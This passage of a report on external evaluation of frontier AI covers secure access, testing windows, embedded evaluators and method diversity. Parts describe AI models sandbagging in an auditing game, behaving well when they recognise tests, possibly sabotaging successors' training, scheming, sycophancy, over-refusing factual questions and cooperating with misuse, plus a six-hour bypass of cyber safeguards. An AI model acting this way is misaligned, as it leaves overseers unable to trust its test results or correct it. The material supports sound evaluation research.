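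The formula also counts every breach as equally bad. Losing a set of test transcripts is embarrassing, and losing the weights could be irreversible.

### Keeping the weights where they are

The "de facto white-box" interface that Casper and colleagues describe keeps the weights on the developer's servers. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) lists it as a separate level of access, just below full white-box access.

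The interface must also control what information leaves it. Bucknall and colleagues note that developers may want to hide activations if someone could use them to reconstruct the model, and that token probabilities can reveal details of its architecture. Returning finished analyses instead of raw activations greatly reduces how much data leaves. If a layer produces 10,000 numbers per token, at two bytes each, the activations for a million tokens come to 20 gigabytes. A probe trained on them is a list of about 10,000 numbers, or 20 kilobytes, and the evaluator can take the probe and its test results without taking the activations. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface of this kind, with a checkpoint that limits what leaves.

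Somebody has to build and maintain such an interface, and evaluators can do only what its designers allowed for, so it might not support a team's unusual technique. If several developers adopted the same standard, all their evaluators would have the same limits, which would undo some of the benefit of giving them access to internals.

Evaluators who work on site can use more of the developer's own tools. *Take SCIFs, it's dangerous to go alone*, a post on the Alignment Forum, proposes secure reading rooms like those that intelligence agencies and the nuclear industry use. Visitors hand over their phones and belongings, the walls block sound and radio signals, and staff regularly search for hidden devices. On-site evaluation is now feasible in at least some cases. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, METR spent six days on site at OpenAI investigating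 the incident, without payment. In 2025, Tlaie and Farrell had called on-site evaluation the preferred format but "currently unfeasible".

For a secure room, the developer must provide space, equipment and staff to supervise visitors. Evaluators must also bring their tests into a building the developer controls.

### Evaluators have secrets too

Bucknall and colleagues define a *privacy problem* as a case where one side needs information that the other wants to hide. Let *P* be what a party wants to keep private and *R* what it requires from the other side, with *M* for the model's owner and *E* for the evaluator. The problem is mutual when both of these overlaps contain something:

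*P*(*M*) ∩ *R*(*E*) and *P*(*E*) ∩ *R*(*M*)

The first might contain activations, and the second might contain the evaluator's test questions. A developer may want to see those questions to check a bad result.

Evaluators want to hide their questions mainly because a model that has trained on them will score well without having the ability or good behaviour the questions were meant to measure. This can happen by accident if the developer's servers log the questions and the logs end up in training data. Even a general description of the method can let a developer aim for a good score. Tests about weapons or hacking may also contain dangerous information. When outsiders tested OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of reasoning puzzles, they used only the "semi-private" questions and withheld the fully private ones.

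If evaluators can't keep their tests private, the benefit of using different methods may fade over time. A new test gives independent information about the first model it is used on, but by the third model, the developer may have trained against it, deliberately or not, and the evaluator would need another. A developer's promise not to keep logs reduces this risk, but the evaluator can't verify it.

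### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that even the computer's owner can't look into. In principle, it lets an evaluator test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, explain roughly how this works:

1. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip and publishes certificates that let anyone recognise the chip's signature.
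2. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and uses it to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory. The cloud company that owns the machine sees only scrambled data.
3. The chip computes a fingerprint of all the software in the enclave and signs it. This step is called *attestation*.
4. The developer and the evaluator each compare the fingerprint with that of the software they agreed on. They can rebuild most of that software from public code to make sure that the fingerprint is right.
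5. If it matches, the developer sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in the test, both over encrypted connections.
6. The enclave runs the test, releases only the results that both sides approved, and shuts down.

Both sides may also want to hide parts of their *code*, which makes step 4 harder. Trask and colleagues allow this as long as the hidden code uses only functions from an approved list, none of which can send data out.

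A first pilot in 2024 used the old public model GPT-2 and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the secrets. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that staff from Anthropic and the UK institute took 28 minutes to agree on the computation and run it, even with everyone on one call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of those 28 minutes.

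In 2026 Google DeepMind let two external evaluators test its proprietary model Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite using PySyft, software written by the nonprofit OpenMined. The nonprofit AVERI used unpublished questions from MLCommons, an industry benchmarking group, and Singapore's AI safety institute used its own unpublished questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the weights, and Google couldn't see the questions or the answers.

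Encryption slows the computing by less than 5%, according to earlier work on the hardware cited in both pilots. The engineering costs far more. Longterm Wiki's *OpenMined Foundation* lists a two-year, $10.9 million grant for developing enclave evaluations of frontier models. Each new evaluation also needs people on both sides to review code. Judging by the 2024 pilot, this review will take much longer than the computing.

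Enclaves still require both sides to trust that the chip's manufacturer and the cloud company won't work together against them, and that the hardware has no serious flaws. Researchers found several such flaws in earlier generations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that it's unclear how well current versions would withstand a determined attack, and that new chips might be necessary. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, however, calls the underlying technology ready for production. Both may be right, since an enclave may be secure enough to protect test questions but not to protect frontier weights from a government.

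The 2026 pilot showed that an enclave can keep a benchmark secret, but it used a small model on a single type of chip and returned summary scores. It didn't test probes, steering or fine-tuning. Larger models have to run on many chips at once, and the timing of messages between the chips might leak information.

Hiding tests from the developer can also make it harder to notice when an AI does something dangerous during them. Anthropic found the 2026 break-ins by reading transcripts of Irregular's tests, which it couldn't have done if an enclave had hidden them. This hardly matters when the test is a set of written questions, but someone needs to watch an agent with hacking tools while it runs. If the developer can't, the evaluator has to do it well.

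### Vetting people and ending their access

Cheaper precautions guard against more ordinary security breaches. Hurel and colleagues recommend controls including background checks, physical security keys for logging in, and credentials that expire automatically when the testing window closes. Automatic expiry costs almost nothing and removes the risk that someone will find an old account that nobody is monitoring.

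METR already does much of this. Only the researchers working on a particular evaluation can see the model's answers, and everyone refers to unreleased models by animal codenames. METR also tests and audits its security at least once a year and gets ongoing advice from outside experts. It published this description in February 2026, a month before the theft of its access key, so good procedures clearly don't prevent every lapse. But they did limit the damage. The researcher whose machine was compromised had no sensitive access, so the thief got only public models. The May incident is less reassuring, because the separation between sensitive and ordinary data had failed before any attacker arrived.

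After these incidents, METR hired a head of security, bought more help from an outside firm and set up alerts for unusual use of its keys. It could afford this because it had about $71 million in new funding commitments over six months. A university group or a new evaluator with ten staff could not easily do the same. If developers demand this level of security from every evaluator, they may end up with a few large, less varied evaluators that each hold several companies' secrets. Letting small teams work in the developer's own secure environment would avoid some of this consolidation.

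### Is the risk manageable?

Developers have a serious case for restricting access. They bear most of the loss if a model leaks, and no nonprofit evaluator could compensate them for it. State-backed hackers might go after an evaluator precisely because it is easier to break into than the developer. Details of how safeguards work would help people get around them. Training data may include users' private information, which the developer has a legal duty to protect. (Bucknall and colleagues mention a less creditable motive as well: secrecy about training data makes it harder for copyright holders to sue.)

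Evaluators reply that these risks are reasons to design access carefully. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly argues that secure infrastructure can allow closer scrutiny with limited loss of security, but that developers and evaluators have put little of what is possible into practice. Developers also accept comparable risks when it suits them, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos to 40 companies.

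The evidence supports the developers' position on sharing weights. LLaMA is the only whole model that leaked in these cases, and it leaked because Meta had sent copies to outsiders. None of the cases shows a loss from supervised access to a model that stays on the developer's servers, which supports the evaluators' position, but very few outsiders have had that kind of access yet, so this is weak evidence. Hurel and colleagues want developers and evaluators to pool their records of security incidents, which would eventually allow a measured figure to replace the assumed 2%.

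## What do longer testing windows buy, and what do they cost?

A developer can lengthen the testing window (the period during which an evaluator can work with a model) without giving the evaluator deeper access. An evaluator who has black-box access for four weeks instead of one learns nothing more about the model's internals, although a thief has more time to steal the evaluator's login. The downsides of a longer window are mostly delay and extra staff time.

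### How long evaluators get

According to Charnock and colleagues, the EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations, though elsewhere they call this a requirement. Testing windows before a release have often been much shorter. The longest on record come from arrangements that don't depend on a single release, such as the exercise in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) and the stay at OpenAI that Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces.

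| Subject | Evaluator | Time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) | External evaluators | 1 week | Charnock and colleagues |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) | Apollo Research, UK AISI | Under a week | Charnock and colleagues |
| Models' hacking ability (2026) | Irregular | Typically 48–72 hours | Irregular |
| The Hugging Face incident at OpenAI (2026) | METR | 6 days on site | noze |
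| Anthropic's internal monitoring and security (2026) | One METR staff member | 3 weeks | METR |
| Top internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI (2026) | METR | 16 February to 16 March | METR |
| OpenAI's models in training, testing and internal use (from November 2026) | Six Apollo Research staff | 4 months | Apollo Research |

Public figures for named models are scarce, so the table can't show what is typical in 2026. The testing windows for both Claude models were about a quarter of the Code's figure or less. METR's month comes to about 20 working days, but METR had to split them among four companies. O'Brien also thinks Apollo, METR and CAISI lack the time and access they need for rigorous testing.

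Days are an imperfect measure of effort. Charnock and colleagues assume that an evaluator keeps the same number of people on the job, so a longer window means more expert hours. But a small nonprofit might have to move half its team to the next model. Also, twenty people can't always do in one week what five can do in four, because many steps have to happen in order.

### What the extra days are for

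Suppose an evaluator runs a model on 100 hacking tasks on Monday. On Tuesday, people read the failed attempts and find that 15 tasks have a missing file and that one of the model's tools keeps timing out. They fix both problems and run everything again. Now the model fails because it loses track of what it has already tried. An engineer spends two days building a note-taking tool, and by Friday the evaluator has its first score worth reporting. Nobody has yet repeated those runs or designed a test for anything the standard tasks leave out.

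The example is invented, but it matches what Charnock and colleagues describe. They say evaluators with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, build their own software around the model or repeat failed tests.

Repeated runs matter most for things a model does only occasionally. If it succeeds at a dangerous task in 10% of attempts, an evaluator who makes 10 attempts has a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) of never seeing it succeed. With 40 attempts, the chance falls to 1.5%.

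UK AISI gave rough durations for different depths of testing in the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which dates from before it changed its name in February 2025:

- *Light* testing is automated. The tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with quality checks and a report.
- *Standard* testing adds elicitation by hand, new attack strategies and some expert red-teaming. It takes one to two weeks.
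- *Elevated* testing includes full expert red-teaming and sometimes studies of how much the model helps people with a task. It can take several weeks.

A worrying or surprising result at one level was meant to trigger the next. Light and standard testing in sequence would take two to four weeks, which fits the Code's 20 business days. Elevated testing would usually need more time. A window of under a week might be too short even to check and write up the light tests. UK AISI acknowledged that if the light tests miss a capability, the later tests that might have found it won't be run.

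Evaluators spend some of the extra time avoiding overestimates. If they improve a harness by trying it repeatedly on the same tasks, it may end up suiting only those tasks. UK AISI therefore used separate tasks for elicitation and for the final score, which means preparing more tasks.

### Do results change with more effort?

A larger token budget improved results in UK AISI's simulated network attacks, and a better harness let GPT-4 Turbo exploit far more memory flaws. The first result partly reflects money, since an evaluator can pay for more tokens without needing many more days. The second is closer to showing what a longer window offers, because building a harness takes time.

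More time can also lower an estimate, as when METR roughly halved its first figure for GPT-5.4. A developer worried about exaggerated findings therefore has its own reason to want a longer window.

Some problems take little time to find. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that UK AISI needed only six hours of expert red-teaming to bypass GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards. OpenAI said that it had dealt with the problem and that its own red-teaming confirmed this, but UK AISI was unable to verify the final configuration. Lack of time may not have been the reason, but a testing window that closes before the developer makes its last changes would also keep evaluators from checking them.

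None of these cases shows what the same team had found after 5 days and after 20. Evaluators could easily record this by dating each finding, but no one seems to have published such a record for a frontier model. People are also most likely to write about striking changes, so these cases probably exaggerate what an extra week usually achieves.

### How many more problems would 20 days find?

Suppose a model has a number of problems, and that on each working day an evaluator has a 5% chance of finding any particular problem that remains. A problem escapes for *d* days with probability 0.95^*d*, so the share found by then is

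1 − 0.95^*d*

The evaluator has found 23% after 5 days and 64% after 20. The weekly gain falls from 23 percentage points in the first week to 10 in the fourth, so returns diminish fairly slowly.

This overstates the gain if the evaluator's method can't find some of the problems at all. With 20% of them in a blind spot, the share found is 0.8 × (1 − 0.95^*d*), which is 51% after 20 days and never gets above 80%. A model that behaves well whenever it recognises a test may be a case of this. Apollo Research cites an analysis by Anthropic in which a tool that puts activations into words found signs of such recognition 16% of the time, although the model never mentioned it. Somebody who reads only the model's written reasoning will miss those signs on day 50 as surely as on day 5. (Extra days would help if the evaluator spent them building a test that the model didn't recognise, but that is a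 change of method.)

Even without a true blind spot, some problems are harder to find than others. Suppose the evaluator has a 9.5% daily chance of finding each problem in one half and a 0.5% daily chance for each in the other half. The average is still 5% at the start, but the evaluator soon runs out of easy problems and makes slow progress on the rest.

| Working days | All equally easy to find | 20% in a blind spot | Half easy, half hard |
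|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | 18% | 21% |
| 20 | 64% | 51% | 48% |
| 60 | 95% | 76% | 63% |

When an evaluator stops finding problems, it may have found nearly all of them or only the ones that were easy to find. The list of findings looks much the same in both cases.

Set-up time has the opposite effect and makes short windows look better than they are. If evaluators spend the first four days fixing broken tasks and tools, a 5-day window leaves one day of searching and a 20-day window leaves 16. With no blind spot, the shares found are then 5% and 56%. This is probably the best argument against windows of under a week. Evaluators could easily reduce the problem by getting their harnesses working on the developer's previous model before the window opens.

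Beyond a few weeks, adding a different method may find more problems than adding time. Ignoring set-up, an evaluator with a 20% blind spot finds 70% of problems in 40 days. Two such evaluators working 20 days each also find 70% if they have the same blind spot, but 78% if their blind spots don't overlap at all. The 78% figure is optimistic because real blind spots will usually overlap to some extent.

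### Delay, staff and a model that keeps changing

If the developer has finished a model and is waiting only for the evaluators, extending the testing window from 5 business days to 20 delays the release by three weeks. The developer loses three weeks of revenue from the model and perhaps some of its lead over a competitor. No developer seems to have published an estimate of this cost, but for a company that releases models every month or two, it could easily exceed all the other costs of an evaluation.

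Evaluators can work at the same time, so a developer that has accepted a four-week delay for one evaluator can give others the same four weeks without adding to the delay. The only additional burden is supporting them.

That support takes a fair amount of staff time. Anthropic answered more than two dozen questions for one review of part of a risk report, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. For an earlier review, in 2025, METR received internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. If each of 25 answers took an hour and a half, including a check for confidential material, they would take one person about a working week. A liaison who spends half of each day on one evaluator would use 10 working days over a 20-day window, and giving five evaluators the same attention would take 50. By these guesses, the support would take weeks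 or months of one person's time, which a frontier developer can spare.

Staffing may be the harder problem. Charnock and colleagues point out that the people who know how to set up secure access may have no time to spare. They suggest a dedicated liaison and standard terms such as AEF-1, so that developers and evaluators don't have to renegotiate everything for each model.

Developers also keep changing models until release. Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much over 20 business days that the evaluator's results no longer describe the version customers get. METR (2026) had a similar problem with a document when it reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report on Claude Opus 4.6. METR received one version of the report dated 11 February and a revised one on 3 March, so it wrote two reviews and an appendix explaining how they differed. Two versions of a model are harder to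 compare than two versions of a report, because nobody can find the changes by reading them.

If an evaluator gets an early version of a model to do something dangerous, the final version can probably do it too, unless the developer has deliberately removed the ability. A clean result is much less likely to hold for the final version, because further training may add dangerous abilities that the evaluator didn't find.

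### Early checkpoints for one evaluator, or 20 days for everyone?

A developer could give every evaluator 20 days with the finished model, or it could give one evaluator checkpoints during training and the others a short window at the end.

Suppose four evaluators use the same method, with the 5% daily chance and 20% blind spot from before, and ignore set-up time. If each has 20 days with the finished model, they work 80 days in total, find 79% of the problems and delay the release by four weeks. If one has checkpoints for 40 days during training and the other three each have 5 days with the finished model, they work 55 days in total, find 75% of the problems and delay the release by one week.

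The second plan's apparent advantage is based on the assumption that every problem in the finished model was already present in the checkpoints. If 30% of the problems appeared only in the final version, the second plan would find 66%. Its advantage also shrinks if the three late evaluators have to spend most of their week on set-up.

The calculation leaves out some benefits of early access. An evaluator with checkpoints can see whether a worrying behaviour appeared suddenly or gradually, and can report it while the developer still has time to change the training. It can also find problems that matter only inside the company, before any customer has the model. Because it tests the model at a different stage, it is also less likely to make the same mistakes as evaluators who test later.

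The mixed plan seems better for most releases if the early evaluator gets the final version for a few days to repeat its most important tests. Twenty days with the finished model makes more sense when the last stage of training has changed a lot, or when the evidence depends on the exact safeguards customers will face.

Evaluators can also keep testing after a model's release, which causes no delay. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to keep access to the same version of a model even after newer versions replace it, so that other people can repeat the results. Testing after release comes too late to inform the release decision, but it lets evaluators finish slow studies and is the easiest way to find out what the short testing period before release missed.

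### Evaluators who stay

Embedded evaluation offers the longest testing window. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about it and talk directly to staff.

In September 2026 Apollo Research gave three reasons why testing only the final checkpoint isn't enough. First, some of the most severe risks may arise during internal use, for instance if a misaligned model sabotages the training of its successor. Second, many risks depend on the company as much as on the model, for example on whether its monitors cover every place where the model runs. Third, models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. Twenty days of testing just before release wouldn't address the first two, because the internal use has already happened and a copy of the model doesn't show how the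 company monitors it. To address the third, an embedded evaluator can look at what the model did in real work inside the company, where there was no test to recognise.

Apollo Research adds that outsiders can't feasibly learn as much about a training run as the developer knows, but that they can build expertise in detecting scheming and use it at several companies. An outside reviewer can also study confidential material and publish only the conclusion.

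METR's four-company exercise is an intermediate case. The companies gave METR access to their internal models, let it read raw chains of thought, and told it how they monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication and could not veto it, but any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the release of its information. The public report appeared on 19 May, about nine weeks after the assessment window closed, so the window was a small part of the whole process. METR assessed the companies at a set time instead of waiting for a release, so the exercise didn't delay one. METR tentatively planned to repeat it in late 2026.

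Anthropic went further in October, when *An update on independent evaluators* (Anthropic, 2026) announced employee-like access for a team from METR. *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the team has six people, who get company equipment and office space. Сизов's Ukrainian article *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) describes more of the terms. METR gets roughly the same tools as Anthropic's own risk team, and Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to METR as they would to colleagues. Anthropic can't veto publication, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

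METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published three weeks later, shows how much redactions can still matter. It examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to redact *any* non-public information in the assessment, which is broader than the October terms. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say how much they rested on redacted evidence, but readers couldn't check most of the reasons for them.

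Anthropic also works with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business Faculty leads the partnership. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of capacity over five years. That money would pay for far more than one testing window, but it shows that embedding evaluators could become much more expensive than providing desk space. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't depend financially on the company they evaluate, yet it is paying Accenture. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better.

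OpenAI's four assessors, including Apollo, have narrower access for particular questions. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), published before that pilot, warns that embedding may achieve little if evaluators have poor access or too few resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions.

### Do evaluators who work inside adopt the company's assumptions?

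Anthropic compares METR's team to the examiners whom regulators station in the largest banks. The obvious worry is that examiners who stay in one bank long enough will start to see its risks the way its managers do.

An AI evaluator could also adopt a company's blind spots without any bad faith. Suppose the company's monitoring system doesn't record a certain kind of action, but its staff assume the records are complete. An evaluator who learns the job from them will search the same records and find nothing, just as they did. An outsider who had never seen the records might have asked the more naive question of whether they were complete. If several embedded teams learn from the same staff, their errors may become more alike even as each team becomes better informed.

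The best evidence so far concerns an evaluator's tact rather than its beliefs. METR admits that its need for good relationships with the four companies influenced the exercise. It offered them the silent exit, set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and avoided conspicuous comparisons between them. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. METR stands by its conclusions. The exercise took place before METR had a team working in Anthropic's offices, so an evaluator can feel this pressure without working on site. The admission is about what METR wrote, and doesn't show that METR failed to notice anything.

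Working outside the developer doesn't guarantee independent thinking either. An outside evaluator with five days and the developer's testing advice has little choice but to accept the developer's view of where to look, while an embedded evaluator at least has the time and access to find out if that view is wrong.

According to Mowshowitz, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. The rule restricts what the public learns, but it also gives Apollo a reason to check what those employees say. Apollo prefers a design in which evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims. This produces clear questions, but a risk about which the developer has claimed nothing could go unexamined.

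The AI Evaluator Forum wants embedded evaluators to be able to speak to a company's board without going through management, and to have funding that continues after an unflattering report. Those conditions protect evaluators who disagree with the company more than those who have come to agree with it without noticing. The letter also treats embedding as an addition to wider outside access, not a replacement for it. Wider access would let a developer give the same model to an embedded team and to an outside team that has no contact with its staff, then compare what each found that the other missed.

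## Do evaluators with different methods find different things?

An embedded team and an outside team can expose each other's misses only if they look into the same question. People who call for diverse evaluators don't always mean that, because "diversity" can refer to any of these arrangements:

- *Different risk areas.* One evaluator tests a model's hacking ability, another its knowledge of biology, another its honesty.
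- *Different methods on the same question.* One evaluator looks for deception by reading transcripts, and another looks for it in the model's activations.
- *Different teams using the same method.* Two evaluators both read transcripts for signs of deception, without seeing each other's work.

For GPT-5, OpenAI mostly divided the external tests by risk area. It calls this open-ended testing, in which outside teams use their own methods to reach a claim about a particular capability. Dividing the tests this way uses specialists well and ensures that somebody examines each area, but it can leave each question with only one evaluator, however many take part. If SecureBio overlooks a biological capability, Irregular won't find it while testing the model's hacking ability.

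A second team using the same method can catch the first team's mistakes or finish work the first team had no time for, but it can't find problems that the method itself can't detect. It is often hard to tell how different two teams' methods are, because teams borrow tools. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes alignment tests that use software UK AISI built on Petri, an auditing tool from Anthropic. UK AISI ran the tests on three Anthropic models and GPT-5 and found no sabotage of research. To the extent that Anthropic used Petri on the same models, UK AISI's result partly repeats Anthropic's own.

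Using a different method sometimes requires no new access. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compares three ways of scoring 2,160 recorded runs of customer-service agents: the benchmark's own scoring, AI judges, and a check at the point where the agent commits to an action. The methods disagreed often enough to matter, and a widely used one could miss a serious type of failure. One AI judge's verdicts also changed depending on what information the prompt contained. The runs covered only two kinds of customer service and two closely related models, so the exact rates probably won't carry over to evaluations of dangerous capabilities. Still, a developer that has already given one evaluator its transcripts could let a second evaluator score them differently at very little extra cost.

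### Three kinds of method on the same five models

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, researchers from UK AISI, Anthropic and the nonprofit FAR.AI used black-box, white-box and training-based methods on the same models. A red team of three or four people prepared five models. Two sandbagged, with Cedar underperforming on many of the tests in the game and Oak only on hacking challenges. The other three (Baobab, Maple and Yew) were harmless, but the red team had given Baobab and Maple odd habits to confuse the investigators.

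A blue team, also of three or four people, had to identify the sandbagging models. For comparison, it had a small model known to be harmless. To win, it had to put the probability of sandbagging at 90% or more for each sandbagging model and at 50% or less for each harmless one, with evidence that a referee found clear.

In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours. It read transcripts, tried many prompts, and used probes for deception. It classified only one model correctly, Oak, but wrote that it was "confident that the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". In the second phase, it had 80 more person-hours and could also fine-tune the models. It classified two correctly, Cedar and Maple.

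| Method | Cedar | Oak | The harmless models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Missed | Suspicious behaviour, but nothing conclusive | Many false alarms |
| Prompting | Missed | Flagged after a gain of 8 percentage points on hacking | Some gained as much as the sandbagging models |
| Deception probes | Pointed to it, but the team didn't trust them | Missed | False signals on Baobab and Maple |
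| Fine-tuning on one worked example | Caught | No time to try it on hacking | Cleared Maple, kept Baobab under suspicion, no time for Yew |

Techniques with the same type of access missed the same sandbagging model, while techniques with different types of access missed different ones. Both black-box techniques gave some reason to suspect Oak but no good reason to suspect Cedar, whereas the probes gave some reason to suspect Cedar but no good reason to suspect Oak. After the game, the researchers built a second kind of probe, trained on examples of sandbagging instead of general dishonesty. It also pointed to Cedar on some tests and missed Oak. A second probe would therefore have added little to the first, but prompting and probes together pointed to both sandbagging models.

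This example includes only two sandbagging models, both made from the same version of Llama, so it illustrates that methods can complement each other but doesn't measure how often they do. The rules also favoured the probes, because the red team could train its models to get past black-box checks but not directly against white-box detectors. A developer that used probes during training might unintentionally produce models that probes no longer catch.

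Fine-tuning could probably have found both sandbagging models without the other methods. When the researchers later trained Oak on one solved hacking challenge, its score rose by about 35 points, which they think would have convinced the blue team. That result would also have overstated the sandbagging, because Oak had been holding back only 13 points. The blue team had not found time to set up training on tasks that involve tools. So a second team using the same method might have found what the first one missed, if it had started with a different task.

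### What happened to the correct suspicion of Oak

The blue team became less accurate about Oak in the second phase. It fine-tuned Oak on examples from two other tests, saw no improvement in hacking, and lowered its confidence that Oak was sandbagging from 93% to 49%. This new method could not detect a model that held back on a single task unless the team trained the model on that task. But the team treated the lack of improvement as evidence that Oak was not sandbagging, and gave it more weight than the prompting results, which had correctly suggested that Oak was.

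This is a problem for any group of evaluators that settles on a joint verdict. Separate reports would have preserved the warning about Oak, although the warning was not very good. In the first phase, the blue team was more confident that Oak was sandbagging on a general reasoning test, where it wasn't, than on the hacking challenges.

Separate reports have the opposite drawback, because they also preserve every false alarm. In the first phase, the blue team was more than 90% confident that each of the three harmless models was sandbagging, though the researchers think it exaggerated its confidence to meet the conditions for winning. If three methods each wrongly flag 20% of harmless models, independently of one another, about 49% of harmless models will get at least one false flag (1 − 0.8³). That is acceptable if someone can check each flag by getting the model to do the dangerous task.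 It is a much bigger problem when the finding is a judgement about whether a model is holding back, because harmless models, like sandbagging ones, often improve with a better prompt or a little training.

Another limit of the game is that one team used all the methods. Yew was a copy of the small comparison model, padded to look larger. The blue team expected a larger model to be more capable, so it found Yew's ordinary mistakes suspicious and ended the game 95% confident that Yew was sandbagging. More methods would not necessarily have helped people who started with that expectation. Giving each method to a separate organisation might have helped, if at least one organisation had started without that expectation.

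### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's public models, with some external safeguards relaxed, and published the results that August. The two companies had developed their tests separately and had far more resources than most evaluators, though neither is an external evaluator in the usual sense.

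Anthropic's tests found more worrying behaviour in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini than in o3. The three models were more willing to cooperate with simulated misuse, and Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) gives detailed instructions for making drugs as an example. According to an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, the models often needed little more than a direct request to cooperate. Every model tested, including Anthropic's own, was sometimes sycophantic, and some endorsed the delusions of simulated users. In these tests, o3 was better aligned than Claude Opus 4 on most measures.

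OpenAI's tests of Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 found different weaknesses (OpenAI, 2025). When asked factual questions without being able to look anything up, the models refused to answer as much as 70% of the time. They also sometimes answered harmful requests framed as questions about history, and a few that weren't disguised. OpenAI ran 13 scenarios designed to tempt a model into scheming, 100 times each. Opus 4 did worse when it reasoned first.

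It is less clear how much of this was new to the company that owned the model. OpenAI wrote that Anthropic's good results for o3 matched its own, and that the problems Anthropic identified generally matched research OpenAI was already doing. It highlighted Anthropic's tests of whistleblowing, "bizarre behavior" and conversations about spirituality as covering specialised areas, and valued them mainly as further confirmation that its models behaved well in unusual situations. OpenAI did not name a flaw in its models that had surprised it, though a company has little reason to publicise one. It also did not compare its findings about Claude with what Anthropic had already reported. The exercise gave the public more information, but it is weak evidence that either company had missed something serious in its own models.

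One of OpenAI's tests offers some evidence that a test's origins affect what it finds. OpenAI took conversations from people who had looked for weak points in its own models and replayed them to two Claude models, which both did slightly better than o3. The Claude models may well have had weak points that nobody at OpenAI had looked for.

In another test, models had to act as a maths tutor and refuse to give away the answer. Sonnet 4 and o3 did best, but they failed on different prompts. Sonnet 4 resisted appeals to authority or sympathy and was more likely to give in when told that the rules had changed. o3 showed roughly the opposite pattern. An evaluator who had tried only one of these approaches would have thought one model much more reliable than the other.

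Anthropic gave a similar reason for comparing findings. According to its report, as quoted by VentureBeat, designing such scenarios involves so many choices that no single research team could explore all the useful ones.

### OpenAI's pilot with four assessors

OpenAI's embedded assessments, announced in November 2026, are the closest real-world example of a developer giving different evaluators different methods. OpenAI agreed a separate scope with each of four organisations, and the first phase covers alignment and safeguards during training and internal use. Mowshowitz quotes the terms for three of the organisations, and Transluce describes its own terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

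| Assessor | Task | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Test four claims about whether models subvert their developer | Selected released and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results, monitoring systems, some researchers |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Samples of checkpoints, transcripts from training and testing, monitoring records |
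| Transluce | Review OpenAI's internal alignment tests | A handful of models, including at least one for internal use only, raw chains of thought, selected tests, many transcripts, safety documents |
| Goodfire | Monitor and debug training runs | Model internals, through Goodfire's own platform |

Apollo's six people have four months to examine the claims that training did not reward subversion, that strong tests and red-teaming don't bring it out, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. METR can set its own priorities within the chosen run and try its own elicitation experiments. It also has a preliminary agreement to test OpenAI's monitors again.

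Transluce has six weeks, starting in early December, to study how well OpenAI's tests detect deception, manipulation and reward hacking. It may also use some of its own tools and tests on the models. It can ask for more access during the pilot. OpenAI decides each request, and Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. A fuller assessment is planned for early 2027.

Transluce accepts no payment, but OpenAI covers Transluce's computing costs and provides devices and a workspace. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says that METR also takes no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. Goodfire's position looks different. Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, who are to use its findings to improve safety, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement resembles contract work. He also passes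 on a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined.

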